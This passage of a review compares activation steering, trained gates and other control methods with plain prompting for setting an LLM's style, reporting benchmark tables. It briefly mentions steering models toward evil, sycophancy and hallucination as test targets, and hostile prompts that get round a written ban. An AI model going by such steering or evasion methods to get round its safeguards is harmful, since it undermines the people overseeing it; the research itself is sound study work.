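| Formal | 99.2% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Informal | 41.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |
| Humorous | 83.9% | 61.5% | 75.8% |
| Serious | 98.2% | 96.5% | 97.6% |

All three methods scored almost perfectly on formal and serious answers, probably because the models write that way by default. The gates clearly improved on a constant strength for humour but failed badly for informality. On Gemma 2 9B, the gate scored 1.1% for informality, compared with 76.8% for a constant strength.

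Some of the low scores for informality may be due to the judge. Its instructions were to rate how formal and polite a text was, so it could have rated a casual but courteous answer as neutral. But constant steering scored 48.1% with the same judge, so the gates must be part of the problem. For example, if the training answers were only slightly casual, a gate could learn to predict them with very little steering.

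#### Two gates at once

A gate that works alone may not work next to another one, because the other attribute's push changes the activations it reads. The researchers therefore trained the gates for each combination together, starting from the separately trained ones, with both pushes active. They paired nine languages with 14 kinds of behaviour, including the four styles above. These are the average scores over all pairs and models:

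| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5% |
| Gates trained one after the other | 78.3% |
| Prompt | 72.4% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8% |
| Constant strength | 49.6% |
| ORBIT | 48.2% |
| K-Steering | 43.2% |

Training the gates together clearly helped. However, most of the 14 behaviours aren't styles. They include false, biased and toxic answers, which a chat model may refuse to give when a prompt asks for them. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether gates control style better than a prompt does. The detailed results for two Llama models, averaged over the nine languages, are more informative.

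| Style, combined with a language | 8B: prompt | 8B: constant | 8B: joint gates | 3B: prompt | 3B: constant | 3B: joint gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 85% | 62% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 83% |
| Informal | 38% | 21% | 20% | 41% | 29% | 31% |
| Humorous | 70% | 25% | 80% | 79% | 22% | 65% |
| Serious | 82% | 48% | 95% | 88% | 75% | 82% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, joint gates did better than a prompt for every style except informality, partly because the prompted model often failed to answer in English when the question was in another language. On the smaller model, the prompt did better than joint gates for all four styles. ORBIT had a low overall average but scored highest for informality, at about 50% on the larger model and 46% on the smaller one.

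The researchers also combined a language, a style and a safety-related behaviour. Joint gates scored at least 80% on every model. But no pair or triple contained two styles, so the study doesn't show whether gates could make a text both formal and humorous.

Steering also made the two Llama models worse at answering knowledge questions. Without steering, their average accuracy on four tests was 70.7%. It fell to 63.9% with two joint gates and to 41.6% with two vectors at constant strength. Joint gates take little compute to run, but each combination needs its own training after the separate gates are ready, so the study's 126 pairs require 126 rounds of joint training per model.

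### Do the comparisons agree?

No study has compared all these methods on the same attributes and models. The table shows how little their tests have in common.

| Method | Attributes combined | Models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic strength | A language with informality or unsafe answers | Mistral 7B | Extra predictions for every token |
| K-Steering | Two or three tones or debate styles | OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B | A trained classifier and its gradients |
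| ORBIT | Several tones or personality traits | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rotations at every layer |
| Joint gates | A language with one or two behaviours | Nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters | Training for every combination |

Where the tests overlap, new methods tend to lose their advantage once other researchers test them. K-Steering beat ordinary steering vectors in its own paper but lost to them in the ORBIT paper. ORBIT beat ordinary steering vectors in its own paper but scored slightly lower than they did in the study of gates. The attributes differed each time, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. Researchers outside the original team have had little time to test the joint gates.

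These studies also did not steer politeness and reading level together, the combination the council requested. ToneBank comes closest, with pairs such as casual and empathetic.

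## Does steering work better than a plain instruction?

For most styles, steering does not work better than a plain instruction if the model has learned to follow instructions. Such a model usually writes fluent, fitting prose when asked for a cheerful or exciting text. In this section, "steering" means activation steering and control of token probabilities, which often have a weaker effect than an instruction or do more damage. Both methods have caught up considerably since 2024, though, and they may work best alongside an instruction.

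People who favour steering point out that its strength is a number, so users can increase it gradually. Users can also derive a vector from sample texts when a style is hard to describe. And because steering acts on every token, its effect shouldn't fade over a long conversation. The arguments for prompting are more practical. Prompting works on models whose internals the user can't access, requires no tuning of layer or strength, and should produce better text.

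### The human ratings in ConGenBench

In 2024, Ashok and Póczos used part of ConGenBench to compare prompts with four methods that adjust token probabilities: FUDGE, DExperts, Air (a variant of DExperts) and NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic predicts how the text would continue after each candidate token and scores that continuation with a classifier. A simpler alternative, reranking, generates several texts and keeps the one the classifier scores highest.

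Each method produced one output per prompt, with 50 prompts for every task except topic, which had 20. Three paid workers rated every output from 1 to 10, once for the requested attribute and once for fluency. The instruction was a single sentence, such as a request to continue the text with a positive sentiment, and nobody tuned its wording. The table shows the attribute ratings for Mistral 7B Instruct, a 2023 chat model. A dash means the pair did not test that method on this model.

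| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting | Ironic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 | 7.91 |
| Instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 | 7.65 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 | 7.18 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 | – |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 | – |
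| DExperts | – | – | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 | – |
| Air | – | – | 6.97 | 6.49 | 6.72 | – |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 7.12 |
| No control | – | – | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 | 6.92 |

The plain instruction beat every control method on all five tasks that allow a comparison, though its lead over FUDGE on sensationalism was only 0.02. It scored within 0.1 of the human writer on those five tasks and fell clearly short only on the sixth, irony, where FUDGE and NeuroLogic ran too slowly to test. Raters found the instructed text slightly more fluent than the human's on five of the six tasks. Prompts also beat the control methods on toxicity and sentiment with two other chat models, Falcon and MPT.

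The human baseline is weak. The paper's first author wrote all the human texts and also the worked examples for the prompts. Ashok and Póczos say the baseline approximates an average person with reasonable writing skills, so it doesn't measure how well a good novelist or journalist would do. The sensationalism task also hardly tests control, because the model with no control scored 7.08 and the human only 7.24.

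An instruction worked much less well for exact counts. When asked to continue a text with exactly five words, the model did so 12% of the time, and it never produced exactly two verbs when asked to. NeuroLogic did no better on either task, but it always produced exactly two sentences when asked to, while the instruction succeeded 92% of the time.

ConGenBench didn't test activation steering, formality or politeness, but its result is a good reason to compare any new control method with a one-sentence prompt. That comparison wouldn't have been useful in many earlier papers on GPT-2.

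### AxBench and the attempts to catch up

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, brought activation steering into the comparison. They took 500 concepts and had each method work them into answers to ordinary requests, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

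score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder features. Lack of tuning can't explain the gap, since the team tried 14 steering strengths for every concept and used the best. Prompting's score also rose by about half from the smaller model to the larger one, while the score for difference-of-means vectors hardly improved. However, another language model wrote the prompt for each concept, so the prompts weren't quite plain instructions.

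This is indirect evidence about style, because getting a model to mention apple trees in an answer about tax is a different task from making the answer polite. The concepts come from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

Several teams then tried to close the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports nearly tripling the score for sparse autoencoders by choosing features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each. Their features came close to the benchmark's LoRA result but stayed behind prompting, which also improved with the new labels.

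Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to obey prompts. This concern matters to someone studying how models represent ideas, but much less to someone who already has a chat model and wants a friendlier email.

Training the steering vector helped more than choosing it well. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector should make the answer with the concept more likely, and cancelling its direction should make the other answer more likely.

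Heyman and Vandeputte went further and trained steering to imitate prompting. Because a prompt affects some tokens far more than others, their method, PSR, learns how hard to push each one:

h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned numbers that set the push for an activation h. A token gets no push when w · h + b is negative. The strongest version does this at every layer and learns to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt causes.

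The table shows AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR beat the prompt on both models because it expressed the concepts more strongly, although its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte also compared PSR with prompting on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, setting PSR to match prompting's average coherence. PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5 7B, against 71.6 for prompting, but led by only about one point on two Llama models.

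AxBench's score can miss damage to anything other than relevance and fluency. The October 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, which includes PSR and the same two Gemma models, also measures losses in areas such as knowledge and safety. In that comparison, any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects overall. PSR's higher AxBench score is compatible with this result, because the extra strength came with side effects that AxBench didn't measure. Someone who needs the strongest possible effect might still accept them.

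### Broad styles are a closer contest

Steering works better when the target is a general manner than when it is a particular word. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), using targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is to make a text more redundant, the more specific target is to restate each point immediately, and the exact target is to include "(i.e.,". They covered language features, sentiment and personality, with eight targets per level in each area and 30 test questions per target.

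GPT-4.1-mini scored the target, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the team again combined them with the harmonic mean. These are the results for language features, averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Broad aim | Specific manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Instruction | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Instruction with three pairs of examples | 2.87 | 3.32 | 3.19 |
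| Difference of means | 2.86 | 2.77 | 0.29 |
| RePS | 2.86 | 2.36 | 1.53 |

At the broadest level, both kinds of vector beat an instruction without examples and tied with one that had them. The difference-of-means vectors expressed the target more strongly than the plain instruction (2.90 against 2.48), but less relevant or less fluent answers reduced their overall lead. For sentiment, the plain instruction led even at the broadest level, with 3.15 against 2.92 for RePS.

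Style goals such as "be more formal" are broad, so AxBench's very large gap between instructions and activation steering probably exaggerates how far steering lags on style. The study of contextual gates supports this for formality, though not for humour. An instruction is the obvious choice for exact wording, because wording has to appear at a particular place in a sentence and a constant push applies everywhere.

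#### A comparison that favours steering

SWAI beat prompting by a large margin on reading level and politeness, but An and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Prompting's near-chance result on reading level is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on a chat model.

In the instruction-tuned diffusion models that An and Han tested, steering's lead over prompting shrank on politeness but stayed large on reading level, so weak instruction-following in base models doesn't fully explain it. This is probably the best result for steering on an ordinary style attribute, though some of the rewritten texts lost the point of the original. On Llama, prompted text also had lower perplexity than SWAI's on politeness (18.6 against 25.9), but higher perplexity on reading level (12.0 against 8.9).

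### How good is the numerical dial?

Length gives the clearest example of a working dial. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a vector for brevity from requests with and without an instruction to be brief. They then asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, for a film plot with dreams, fist fights and superpowers:

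| Steering strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |

Each increase shortened the text, and answers to 50 other requests followed the same trend. But going from 0 to 5 removed 96 words, while going from 5 to 10 removed only 25, so a user who wants 150 words still has to experiment.

Adjusting the steering strength is a less reliable way to control tone. The emotions that Diallo and colleagues steered didn't increase evenly with strength, and the traits that Bas and Novak tested faded again when the strength was too high. Strength also has no standard unit, so 0.15 for one vector isn't comparable to 0.15 for another.

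Plain instructions also control the degree of a style imprecisely, as the miscalibration in Chang and colleagues' tests showed. A well-tested vector probably offers finer control, but it has to be tested first for every attribute and every kind of text. A prompt needs no such preparation, and if the result is too stiff, the user can say so.

### Styles that are hard to put into words

Suppose a company likes the tone of its old newsletters but can't say what makes it distinctive. A prompt such as "write like us" wouldn't help because it doesn't specify the tone, but an experimenter could build a steering vector from the newsletters without having to describe it.

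The argument is reasonable, but these benchmarks can't test it because each of their targets starts as a description in words. PSR has the same problem, since it learns from answers that a model wrote in response to such a description.

A prompt can also contain sample texts, so a vector built from the newsletters should be compared with a prompt that includes several of them. The evidence on examples is mixed. Three pairs of examples helped at all three levels of detail in Xu and colleagues' tests, whereas two examples lowered the ratings on five of ConGenBench's six tasks. Adding more examples helped little with broad targets and could hurt with exact wording. A vector can draw on thousands of texts without taking up space in the prompt, which may help with a subtle style, but that would need testing.

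### Does an instruction wear off?

Stolfo and colleagues steer at every token partly because earlier evidence suggests that models follow an instruction less closely as they write. But they tested only single answers, as did ConGenBench, AxBench and Xu and colleagues' benchmark, so none of the four supports steering's supposed advantage over a long chat.

Constant steering may not be the right remedy. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering briefly, sometimes on only one token, often keeps much of the effect of steering throughout and does less harm to general abilities. Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering only the first token mostly failed. The model can also draw on an instruction at every later token, and an application can repeat the instruction before each reply. A useful experiment would compare repeating the instruction with using a steering vector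 after, say, fifty turns.

There is stronger evidence that users can't easily override steering with a prompt. The RePS team used vectors to suppress concepts, and the suppression withstood hostile prompts that got around a written ban. A company that wants its chatbot to stay civil might value this. But the test covered forbidden concepts rather than style, and a user who asks a chatbot to be less formal usually has a good reason.

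### Using both

Anyone with access to the model's internals can combine steering with a written instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on format instructions, such as writing in lower case or answering in JSON, a structured data format. They gave the model the written instruction and also applied a single-layer version of PSR. The table shows the share of answers that followed the instruction, with coherence out of 100 in brackets.

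| Model | Instruction | Instruction and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% (84.6) | 89.8% (82.2) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% (88.6) | 83.2% (84.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% (81.5) | 85.5% (75.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% (94.8) | 93.1% (94.6) |

Combining steering with an instruction beat the instruction alone on all four models. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral but hardly at all on the larger Gemma.

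Steering can also help when a model ignores an instruction to avoid a word. In work by Stolfo and colleagues, a model used the word "step" after being asked not to. Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely, so the team instead built a vector from requests to include "step" and subtracted it. The model's answer then no longer contained the word.

The results for tone are less impressive than those for formats and forbidden words. Steering was clumsier than rewording the prompt at undoing the side effects that Cho and colleagues found, although Chang and colleagues' prompts didn't remove unrequested changes either. Lai and colleagues came closest to testing a combination of the two, since they always gave Llama 3 an instruction and also switched off neurons. Switching off neurons helped most where the instruction alone usually failed, as in making polite sentences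 rude, but most of those rewrites still weren't rude enough.
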